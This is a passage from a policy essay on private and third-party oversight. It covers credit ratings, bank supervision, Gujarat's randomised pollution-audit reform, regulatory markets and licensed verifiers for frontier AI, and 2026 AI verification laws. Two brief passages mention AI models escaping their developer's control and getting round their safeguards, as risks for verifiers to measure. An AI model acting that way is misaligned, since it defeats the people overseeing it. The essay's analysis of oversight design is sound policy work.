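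Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang re-examined the question in 2015 and disagreed. Something about an industry may lead its companies both to hire Fitch and to receive higher ratings, a problem economists call endogeneity. For example, if Fitch did especially well in industries whose companies were becoming safer in ways that the usual financial figures missed, ratings would rise along with Fitch's market share even if no agency had relaxed its standards. Once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. They concluded that the agencies had not sacrificed their reputations to win business.

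The two studies differ on what would have happened to ratings if Fitch had not grown, which nobody can observe. The later study seriously weakens the claim that competition inflated corporate ratings. But ratings could have become less informative even if their overall level didn't change, because an agency could rate some companies too high and others too low. Competition may have done harm in corporate bonds, but the evidence is much less certain than the evidence from Chile.

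Research on who pays overseers is more consistent. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake. The paper also cites research on complex bundles of debt, which found that the team monitoring old ratings judged these bundles more accurately than the team in the same agency that dealt with clients. This suggests that the agency had the skill to be accurate, but that its staff used it less when a sale depended on the rating.

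### Banks with two supervisors

In the United States, a bank with a state charter has both a state and a federal supervisor, and at many of these banks the two take turns leading examinations. Because the schedule is set in advance, the bank can't pick its examiner. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used these rotations in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) to compare how the same bank fared under each supervisor.

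Federal and state supervisors grade banks on the same scale, from 1 for a sound bank to 5 for one close to failing. Federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. Under federal supervision, banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital to absorb losses. Banks failed more often in states whose supervisors were especially lenient compared with federal supervisors.

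State supervisors defend their role by citing their knowledge of local banks and businesses. A state examiner might leave a bank's grade alone because a struggling borrower is likely to recover, and a needless downgrade can make a bank stop lending to sound businesses. This defense is reasonable because a federal downgrade doesn't prove that the federal examiner was right. The higher failure rates in lenient states are evidence against it, though those states may also have had weaker economies.

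The study shows that overseers can apply the same rules with unequal strictness. It does not show that state supervisors were lenient to win clients, since the rotation gave the banks no choice of examiner. If anything, it illustrates an advantage of having a second overseer, because when a state examiner was too lenient, the mistake usually lasted only until the federal examiner's turn.

Banks can choose their supervisor by changing their charter. In March 2007 Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency funded by fees from the institutions it supervised. Washington Mutual, which the agency also supervised, provided more than a tenth of its revenue. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the agency. This fits well with the idea that overseers become lenient when they depend on fees from those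 they oversee, but a few cases from a national housing crash can't show how much the fees weakened supervision.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat decided that government inspections were failing to control industrial pollution. It ordered factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who would visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. To guard against conflicts of interest, the court required audit teams to have scientific qualifications and be recertified every two years, and it barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose the right to audit.

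By 2009 hardly anyone trusted the reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but it cost about 40,000 rupees to take and analyse all the required samples at a textile plant, the most common kind. Some auditors were evidently making up readings. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report to one of their funders, Duflo and colleagues add that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their auditing businesses, saying they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

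The researchers and the regulator tried a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, left 240 randomly chosen ones under the old rules and made four changes for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
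- Engineers from independent colleges went back unannounced to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For particles in chimney smoke, the old-system auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% of plants exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the legal limit was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in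 the engineers'.

The new system reduced this false reporting by about 80%. Even auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful about the plants in the new one. Since the same firms could measure accurately under different incentives, the old system's problem was mostly its incentives. Some false reporting continued in the new system, where 39% of the auditors' readings for chimney particles were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

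About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. On average it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, and most of the improvement was in waste water. Biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, averaged about 150 milligrams per litre at plants in the new system and 300 at the others. Air pollution did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

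The number of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant, or ordered its electricity cut off, in more than 70% of its responses to readings over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of its responses to readings only slightly over. Better audits changed what plants did only to the extent that the regulator was willing to act on them.

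A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the average difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They had good reason to think those readings were real, since the plants had long records of violations, but the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers who repeated the readings might have started colluding with the auditors.

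The journal article puts the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300. Both figures are rough, because the researchers valued the cleaner air and water using pollution charges from other countries and could measure only part of what the plants spent on cleaning up. The report to the funder is more cautious and says the data can't rule out a net gain of zero.

### Which change made the difference?

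Because all 233 plants got the same package, the experiment can't separate the effects of the package's parts. Other comparisons in the data provide some evidence about two of them.

| Change | Why it might help | Evidence of a separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A plant can't shop for a lenient auditor | None |
| Flat fee from a central fund | A plant can't reward a favourable report, and the auditor can afford to take the samples | None |
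| Repeated readings | False reports become easier to catch | Tentative |
| Bonus for accuracy | Honest measurement pays better | Fairly good, though not from random assignment |

The bonus seems to have had an effect. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling, but when the bonus began at the start of the second year, reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other plants. Something else could have changed for those plants at the same time, though nothing obvious did. The repeated readings seem to have had an effect too. Auditors became more accurate at old-system plants after the engineers had recently checked one of their clients in that system, apparently because they realised that someone might check those plants too.

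Higher pay by itself probably did little. Audit firms that worked under both systems had the extra income but still reported less truthfully under the old rules. Without checks, an auditor could have kept the higher fee and invented the readings as before.

The changes probably also depended on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business, and occasional repeat visits might not be enough to deter them. If the regulator assigned auditors but let the fee fall below the cost of sampling, auditors would still have a reason to skip the samples. A government that copied only one of the four changes should therefore not expect an 80% drop in false reports.

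The researchers also tested a more traditional remedy, increasing government inspections at randomly chosen plants from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. Inspectors found more violations and sent more warnings, but in an early analysis, pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. The extra visits rarely led to heavy penalties, perhaps because the regulator already knew who the worst polluters were. So a second overseer may add little if it mostly finds violations that nobody will punish.

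### When competition is useful

In the second year of the Gujarat experiment, the auditors still competed, because their bonuses depended on how they ranked against one another. But they won by matching an independent measurement instead of by pleasing the plant. Competition improves oversight when accuracy wins business, which depends largely on who chooses the overseer, who pays it and whether anyone re-checks its work.

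| System | Who chooses the overseer | Who pays it | Who re-checks its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York emissions tests | The driver | The driver | The state audits garages, sometimes undercover |
| Chilean inspections, in towns with several stations | The driver | The driver | Officials visit weekly but rarely see manipulation |
| Corporate credit ratings | Usually the borrower | Usually the borrower | Investors, once they see who defaults |
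| American banks with state charters | A fixed rotation, unless the bank changes its charter | The bank pays the state supervisor | The other supervisor, at its next turn |
| Gujarat's audits before the experiment | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat's experimental audits | A lottery | A central fund | Independent engineers repeat one reading in five |

Governments can also make overseers compete for the right to serve an area instead of for each customer. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each Chilean market to one company, chosen by public tender, as Ireland, Portugal and Spain already do. The company would be the only overseer in its market but not the only authority, because the ministry could replace it. The researchers found that larger tenders had brought more bidders and lower prices, so one company per market need not make inspections more expensive.

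By one estimate, every dollar Chile spends on emissions tests in Santiago brings $3.60 in benefits, and having a single company run all the stations would raise this to $5.90. The estimate optimistically assumes that a station with no competitors would reject every car in poor condition. Bribes would still be possible, and a company that had run all of a city's stations for ten years might be hard to replace.

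If a sole provider is politically impossible, the government could assign each driver to one of several stations. Drivers with a good reason to go elsewhere could swap places with someone or pay a tax to switch. Chilean officials warned the researchers that a court might find such limits on choice unconstitutional unless the government could show a clear public benefit.

Re-checking is the hardest of the three conditions to copy in other fields. Engineers in Gujarat could repeat a pollution reading within days, using the same method at the same place. A bank's condition may take years to emerge, and the AI verifiers that developers pay will often have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. A second overseer in such fields can still repeat the tests and inspect the records, but this would only catch invented results and would not reveal that the test itself was bad.

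Gujarat later redesigned its audits to reduce conflicts of interest, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). India's 2025 national rules adopt part of the remedy. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that auditors will be assigned at random and may not audit companies they have advised or have financial ties to. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, Mongabay India notes. If companies can negotiate fees, or if fees are too low to cover the samples, random assignment may achieve much less than it did in the experiment.

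Under the rules, a government official's report prevails if it conflicts with an auditor's, though the official must have written reasons and a senior colleague's approval, according to LiveLaw's *Green Audits*. This protects the public from dishonest auditors much more than from captured or careless officials. Yet Gujarat's court had turned to private auditors in 1996 because official inspections were not working.

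## Licensed private verifiers

Gujarat's auditors only measured pollution. The government set the limits and decided what to do about plants that exceeded them. Some proposals for AI would give private overseers a bigger role by letting them write many of the detailed rules too. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes the best-known version, the regulatory market, in which the government decides what result companies must achieve and government-licensed private regulators compete to get companies to achieve it.

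Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI when they first published the idea and is now at Anthropic, so he is proposing a way to regulate his own employer.

A later version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), argues that legislators and officials struggle to turn a goal such as "safe AI" into technical requirements, and that they work more slowly than the companies. Governments therefore tend to leave the requirements to standards bodies, where industry has a lot of influence. But setting requirements also involves choices about values, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster progress, and voters can't hold a standards body to account for those choices. In a regulatory market, elected governments would make those choices and private regulators would solve the technical problems.

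### How a regulatory market works

Suppose a government wants a regulatory market for self-driving taxis. It would proceed in five steps:

1. The government sets an outcome standard, such as no more than one injury crash per million miles. The standard states the result and leaves the method open.
2. Private regulators apply for licences. Each has to show that its methods can achieve that result.
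3. The law requires every taxi company to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but lets the company choose which one.
4. The regulators compete on price and method. One might inspect every software update before the company installs it, while another might monitor live data from the cars. Neither can offer a looser crash limit.
5. The government checks the regulators' results. If one regulator's taxis crash too often, it loses its licence and its clients have to find another.

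Chile's car inspections lacked the fifth step. A station could pass a dirty car without ever having to show that the car was clean. By contrast, a taxi regulator that approved a dangerous fleet would soon have the crashes on its record.

Hadfield and Clark want private regulators partly because companies have more money to spend on research. In 2017 the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total, while Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development. If regulators could profit from better methods, investors might pay to develop them. A bank's regulator, for example, could build software that continually samples the bank's transactions and tests its AI systems.

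A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries and adapt its service to each country's standards, or governments could agree to accept one another's standards. This would spare companies repeated tests, but it could also spread one regulator's mistake around the world, as happened when other countries relied on the American approval of the 737 MAX. Hadfield and Clark don't expect regulatory markets to suit every case.

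### Self-regulation, auditing and certification

Several older arrangements also give private bodies a role in oversight. These arrangements differ mainly in who sets the goal and who works out what companies must do to reach it.

| Arrangement | Who sets the goal | Who works out the detailed requirements | Must the company take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The company or its industry | The company or its industry | No |
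| Ordinary auditing | Usually the law or a standards body | Usually the law or a standards body | Often |
| Delegated certification | The government | Mostly the government | Yes |
| Regulatory market | The government | Competing private regulators | Yes |

OpenAI's decision to release Astra was self-regulation, since the company wrote the danger thresholds and judged its own model against them. By contrast, an accountant audits a company's books against rules that somebody else wrote. Under delegated certification, a government lets private people carry out its checks. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Clark and Hadfield treat that case and the credit ratings that preceded the 2008 financial crisis as warnings about how private oversight can fail.

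They find legal services in England and Wales a more encouraging example. A public board there oversees several approved regulators of lawyers, and some firms that handle house sales can choose between two of them. This is close to a working regulatory market, but the risks are much smaller than in frontier AI, because a badly handled house sale mostly hurts the client, who can complain.

### Ball's voluntary alternative

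Clark and Hadfield would require companies to hire a regulator, whereas *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme with an incentive to join. A developer could opt in to oversight by a government-authorised private body, which would check whether the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would gain protection from tort liability, the duty to compensate people for wrongful injury, when customers misused its models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could still sue the criminal but generally not the developer. The protection would not extend to civil rights or consumer protection law.

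Ball wants the private bodies to oversee whole companies instead of individual models. Developers update their models almost weekly, so a certificate for one version could soon be out of date. Overseeing the company would also cover models that it uses internally and never sells, which would narrow the information gap.

As in a regulatory market, the government could authorise several private bodies with different prices, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. But under Ball's proposal, a developer that found the rules pointless or too costly could go without a private regulator and risk lawsuits instead. This option limits how burdensome and how strict the private bodies can be. If a developer expects $30 million a year in claims over misuse, it has little reason to spend $100 million a year on certification and extra safeguards. Nobody knows how much protection from such claims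 is worth, because American courts have not settled how far developers are liable for what their customers do.

The choice between the two schemes depends partly on which developers cause most of the danger. A voluntary scheme could help careful companies that lack good standards to develop some, and legislators may find it easier to pass. But a careless company might not join, so if the main worry is one such company, only a mandatory scheme is sure to cover it.

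### How to pay the regulators

A private regulator that invests in good tests has higher costs than one that approves companies with little scrutiny. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used game theory in *Both Eyes Open* to study how a government could make the investment worthwhile. They found that the most obvious method, paying regulators for each unsafe company they catch, doesn't work.

In the model, two companies race to build a new AI system. Each regulator first decides whether to be careful or cheap, and the companies see which kind they have before deciding how to behave. In the main example, a reckless company skips its safety work and moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, but has a 60% chance of a disaster that wipes out its gains. A careful regulator catches a reckless company 60% of the time, and a cheap one never does. A company that is caught has to slow down to half the speed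 of a safe one.

Safety work costs a company 1 unit, and winning the race is worth 100. Leaving out some early revenue that doesn't affect the results, the formulas give each company these average earnings:

| Regulator | The company's choice | If its rival is safe | If its rival is reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Safe | 49 | −1 |
| Cheap | Reckless | 60 | 30 |
| Careful | Safe | 49 | 39 |
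| Careful | Reckless | 44 | 19 |

Whatever its rival does, a company earns more by being reckless under a lax regulator and more by being safe under a careful one. Under a lax regulator, both companies therefore end up with 30 each, though they would have earned 49 each if both had been safe. Careful regulation makes even the companies better off, but it lowers the regulator's payoff by 1 unit.

The government can't tell directly which regulators are careful, so a flat payment to all of them would change nothing. Bova and colleagues compare two other ways to pay them. Under "bounty" incentives, a regulator receives money only when it catches a reckless company. Under "vigilant" incentives, every regulator receives money, but the government takes it back if it discovers that the regulator missed a reckless company. If the payment is 1.2 units in both cases, a regulator earns:

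| How the companies behave | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, cheap regulator | Vigilant, careful regulator | Vigilant, cheap regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reckless | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The middle row matters most because it describes companies that respond sensibly to the regulator they have. Bounties fail there because they pay a regulator only for catching violators, and a careful regulator deters violations and then has nobody to catch.

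The bounty in this example is too small even if every company is always reckless, because a 60% chance of 1.2 units is worth 0.72, less than the extra cost of being careful. A bounty above about 1.7 would be large enough, but no bounty would reward a careful regulator whose companies behave well. Bova and colleagues add that bounties would tempt regulators to exaggerate or invent violations.

Vigilant incentives work in the middle row because the careful regulator keeps its payment and the cheap one loses it. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being careful, which is 1 unit here. If cheap regulators caught half of the reckless companies instead of none, the payment would have to exceed about 1.33, because a cheap regulator would sometimes catch both companies by chance and keep the payment.

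The last row shows the scheme's weakness. Once companies are always safe, a regulator that spends little on testing earns more than a careful one, so some regulators relax and some companies become reckless again. Bova and colleagues simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that tended to copy whoever was doing best. With bounties, regulators stopped investing in good tests and companies behaved as if nobody regulated them. With vigilant incentives, many regulators stayed careful, though not all.

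The benefit was concentrated in what Bova and colleagues call the dilemma zone, where society would be better off if companies were safe but the companies would not choose to be safe on their own. When recklessness makes a company 1.5 times as fast, the formulas give a dilemma zone from about 33% to about 78% disaster risk. When it makes a company four times as fast, the zone begins at 75%. Outside the zone, careful regulators could do harm by slowing companies down when society would have preferred speed. A detection rate of about 60% gave the best balance in the simulations, and payments well above the minimum made overregulation worse. But the basic model includes only the companies' own gains and losses. When Bova and colleagues added large harms to other people, overregulation mattered much less and strict regulation became easier to justify.

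They also compared the market with a government agency that caught reckless companies at the same rate. The agency deterred all the recklessness in the dilemma zone, but it caused far more overregulation outside the zone than the market did. This comparison is unfair to the agency, because the model makes it enforce the rules even where they do more harm than good, while real agencies can choose what to enforce.

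A bigger limitation is that companies in the model can't choose their regulators, so it leaves out forum shopping, which did the damage in Chile. It also leaves out bribery and capture. Bova and colleagues accept that companies would probably pay more to regulators they expected to be lenient. They argue that a market might still resist capture better than a single agency, since a company would find it hard to collude with most of its regulators. That protection disappears if the company needs approval from only one of them.

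The model helps answer the narrower question of what to reward. A government that wants regulators to prevent harm should pay them for prevention even when there is nothing to catch. It should also penalise them for what they miss, so it needs a way to find out what they missed.

### The laws and bills of 2026

American legislators have begun to turn these ideas into law. They usually call the verifier an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers or systems. California was the first state to act, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 on September 9, 2026, along with a companion law, Assembly Bill 1405.

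California's SB 813 expressly lets developers operate in the state without an audit or an independent verification organization (IVO), according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It puts the state's Government Operations Agency in charge of designating IVOs. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026) suggests that companies must now hire auditors, which SB 813 does not require.

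The bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that earlier drafts were quite different. At first, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies for three years at a time to certify models. If a certified model hurt someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. This was a weaker form of Ball's proposal. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, was behind the bill, according to Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators later dropped the presumption and gave the job of designating the bodies to a new state commission, then dropped the commission too.

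Under the final law, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can cite its audit in court, and the injured person can argue that the audit was poor or irrelevant to the harm.

The agency has until January 1, 2028, to publish its criteria for IVOs and its procedures for suspending or removing them. Grounds for removal will include conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and cybersecurity lapses. Each applicant will propose its own benchmarks and methods. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. AB 1405 adds a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

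California has therefore created a quality mark for verifiers, not a regulatory market. The law sets no outcome standard for the models and doesn't require anyone to buy verification. It could still be useful if other laws, customers or insurers start to require an assessment from a designated IVO.

The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that would also override some state laws, is much closer to what Clark and Hadfield proposed. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs. A developer would have to hire one if, over the previous three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Smaller frontier developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would need only a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own safety frameworks, and the auditor would not need a licence.

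An auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed a bad framework perfectly, whereas an IVO would have to judge whether the framework and the company's conduct kept the risk of catastrophe acceptable. The IVO would review models in internal use as well as those on sale, and report at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether the plan was good enough. Companies that broke these rules could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

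| Measure | Who approves the verifier | Who selects and pays it | Must developers use one? | Legal benefit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | The company, if it wants an assessment | No | A court may consider the audit | Signed in September 2026; criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | State registry of auditors | The law regulates auditors, not who hires them | No | None for developers | Signed in September 2026 |
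| Illinois SB 315 | No licensing scheme | The developer | Yes, the largest ones | None beyond compliance | Enacted; audits start in January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessments | US Commerce Department | The developer | Yes, the very largest ones | None for developers; IVOs are immune from most lawsuits | Introduced in July 2026, not passed |

Connecticut is taking a smaller step with a pilot, and Virginia has chosen to study the idea. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it would lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

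California may soon go further. On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act, which would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies. It would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Auditors who work inside a company could see experiments and internal models that occasional visitors would miss. They could also come to share their coworkers' outlook, a common route to capture. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that a federal discussion draft, which nobody has formally introduced in Congress, could conflict with some of California's new proposals if it became law.

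### Developers hiring their own referee

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both make developers hire a verifier but let them choose which one. Gujarat's audits and, less clearly, credit ratings suggest that this choice can make private overseers lenient. California's ban on fees that depend on the result removes the most direct form of pressure, but a company can still pay a strict verifier in full and then replace it.

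The pressure could be especially strong in frontier AI because IVOs would have so few clients. If five developers had to hire IVOs and three IVOs shared the work, each would have one or two clients. Losing one could cost an IVO half or all of its income. A Gujarati auditor with dozens of factories as clients could better afford to lose one.

The FRONTIER Act includes some protections. An IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary at the same time as to the developer, so the developer could not suppress it. The Under Secretary could order another assessment at any time to check the findings, much as Gujarat's engineers repeated the auditors' readings. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke an IVO's licence on finding that models it had verified did not keep risk at an acceptable level. The IVO could keep its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix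 that the developer failed to carry out.

This last rule resembles Bova and colleagues' vigilant incentives. An IVO would earn its fee whether or not it found anything, but would risk its whole business by missing a serious danger, and would also have good reason to put bad news in writing. The rule works less well if the danger takes years to appear, because the IVO would collect fees in the meantime and might never be penalized for the mistake.

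The bill forbids the ordinary auditors of large developers to accept fees that depend on their findings. Its section on verification has no such ban for IVOs and leaves their conflicts of interest to later regulations. Congress could go further by having the Under Secretary assign an IVO to each developer and pay it from a common fund. That would remove most of the pressure to be lenient, but also the developers' choice of IVO, which drives competition in a regulatory market. IVOs could still compete if the Under Secretary gave more work to those whose findings proved most reliable.

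### A profession that barely exists

AI verifiers have little of what accountants can draw on, such as professional exams, agreed methods and lessons from more than a century of lawsuits. BSA, a trade group for software companies, objected to SB 813 partly for this reason. It argued that California should first establish where independent verification was necessary, and warned that officially approving immature methods could lock in the wrong ones. BSA's members have an interest in avoiding audits, but the Center for Democracy and Technology, which does not represent the industry, has similar doubts about today's tests.

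The best reply is that waiting may not produce a profession either. Few people will train to verify frontier models, and few investors will pay for better tests, until someone is required to buy the service. Hadfield and Clark expect such a requirement to attract both. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO hire specialists for part of an assessment, so a small organisation would not need its own experts on both computer security and biological weapons. The IVO would remain responsible for all of the work.

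The bill would not require developers to hire an IVO until at least a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one with room for clients. This avoids requiring a service that nobody can provide, but the duty might never begin if no applicant qualified. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on how many IVOs existed, whether they could meet demand and what kept others out of the market.

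Many of the people best able to check AI companies work for those companies. The Under Secretary could license only applicants that had shown their independence from the AI industry. A strict reading of that condition could exclude most of the experts, and a loose one could fill the IVOs with people who hope to return to their old employers. Regulators in other fields often make staff wait before taking a job with a company they have overseen. A similar rule for IVO staff would help, but it could also make recruitment harder.

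To encourage new IVOs, the bill would protect them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. The only exception is for deaths or serious injuries caused by an IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, a small organisation might not be able to get insurance, since one claim could run to billions of dollars. But the protection also removes one of the main reasons for an IVO to be careful, because victims could not sue it for negligence as investors can sue an accounting firm. The main deterrent to carelessness would have to be the threat of losing its licence.

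### Measuring acceptable risk

The taxi regulators in the earlier example had to keep crashes below a set number, and anyone could count the crashes. The FRONTIER Act instead requires "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means safeguards good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

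This is an outcome standard in form, because it states a result and leaves the method to the IVO. But suppose a model will bring $50 billion in benefits and might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of disaster is 1%, which makes the expected harm $10 billion, and fails if the chance is 10%, which makes it $100 billion. Two competent IVOs could easily disagree by that much about something that has never happened. They would also have to estimate the benefits, relying heavily on the developer's forecasts.

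Another weakness of the definition is that it lets a developer take more risk as the benefits grow, even if the benefits go to its customers and the risk falls on everybody else. A model can also meet the definition when the developer could have made it safer at little cost. In the example with a 1% risk, a $10 million safeguard that halved the risk would reduce expected harm by $5 billion, but the model would pass without it. The Under Secretary could close part of this gap through the minimum requirements for safety frameworks that the bill calls for.

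A record without catastrophes would be weak evidence that an IVO was doing its job well. Suppose the government wants each of five developers to keep its risk of catastrophe below one in 1,000 per year. If they all only just meet that standard, there is about a 95% chance of no catastrophe in ten years. If lax IVOs let the risk rise to ten times that level, there is still about a 60% chance of no catastrophe. The government would probably learn nothing from ten years of results, and anything it did learn would come from a catastrophe that had already happened.

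Advocates can reply that regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors also manage rare disasters, and do so by watching for the smaller failures that come before them. An AI regulator could count thefts of model weights, times a model got round its safeguards, and known flaws that a verifier failed to find in a test. These are much easier to measure than the chance of a catastrophe. But the more a government relies on such substitutes, the more it has to decide for itself which ones matter. It would then be doing much of the technical work that a regulatory market was supposed to leave to private regulators.

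### Judging the judges

The government would need enough expertise to tell a good verifier from a bad one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could license an applicant only after finding every part of its plan adequate, and would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the applicant's methods obsolete. An official who couldn't judge those methods would have to rely on the applicant's own claims about them.

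Even simple supervision of auditors costs money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an early version of California's auditor law, from the agency that would run it. Under that version, the agency would mainly enrol auditors and let the public report misconduct. Repeating an auditor's tests on a frontier model would also require scarce experts and a lot of computing power.

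Even if the government has to be able to repeat the verifiers' work, it needs far fewer people to check a sample than to do all the work itself. In Gujarat, engineers repeated only one reading in five, and that seems to have been enough to make auditors more careful. The bill would also let the Under Secretary seek advice from expert panels on particular dangers, which would help an office that could not afford a full-time specialist in each.

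Having several IVOs can also make the government's job easier, because an official can see that two verifiers disagree without knowing the right answer. The Under Secretary could ask a second IVO to repeat an assessment and then investigate only where the two disagreed. This would expose a verifier that was careless or too eager to please its client. It would not help if both relied on the same faulty test, so the government would still need staff or outside analysts who could judge the tests.

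## Independent analysis and rival institutions when the official overseer fails

Officials who rely on a bad test may need an outsider to tell them it is flawed. Independent analysis is evidence about a technology from people who don't need its overseer's permission to produce it. A rival institution is a body that can take over part of the overseer's role, such as testing products or setting standards. A few people with a small grant can produce an independent analysis, but a rival institution needs steady funding and usually a law or contract to make its decisions binding.

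### Protesting or building an alternative

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation that performs badly. People can leave it, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Someone who dislikes a brand of coffee buys another, but a resident unhappy with the local police usually complains to the council, because moving house is expensive. People are more likely to complain when leaving is hard, when they expect somebody to listen, or when they feel loyal to the organisation.

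When people can leave a failing institution for a rival, fewer may stay to complain and push it to improve. Hirschman argued that Nigeria's state railway stayed so bad despite competition from lorries because the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained the loudest, were the ones who switched. The railway could afford to lose them because the government covered its losses.

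The public can rarely switch overseers. People who live near a reactor can't choose a different nuclear regulator, so they have to protest, sue or vote. A rival institution gives them an alternative, but building one takes far more resources than protest. It makes most sense when protest has failed repeatedly and somebody with power is willing to use the new body's findings. The possibility of a rival can also make protest more effective, since an overseer has more reason to listen to critics who might replace it. But a new body can also weaken protest by drawing critics away. If an AI company's most careful safety researchers leave to join an outside evaluator, the company loses the people most likely to object from within.

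Whether they want to protest or to build, newcomers need five things:

- **Access to data**, such as the product itself, test results or internal records.
- **Expertise** to understand the data and find mistakes in the official case.
- **Money** from someone who doesn't control the findings.
- **A forum that must answer**, such as a court, a public hearing or a regulator with a duty to respond.
- **Legal protection** for the analysts and for insiders who help them.

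### Emergency cooling and the Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In the spring of 1971 Daniel Ford, a young economist at Harvard, noticed that the public had 30 days to request a hearing on a new reactor in Plymouth, Massachusetts. He took the matter to the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology two years earlier, which filed a petition hours before the deadline. The physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel described what followed in *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a chapter of a 1974 book that is openly sympathetic to the challengers.

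The dispute was about what happens when a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water. The chain reaction stops, but radioactivity keeps heating the fuel, which will melt unless an emergency system refloods the core within a minute or so. In late 1970 engineers in Idaho tested such a system on a small model, and escaping steam swept the emergency water out through the broken pipe. The model was too crude to show that a real system would fail. But the AEC relied on computer programs to predict how real systems would behave, and they had not predicted the test result.

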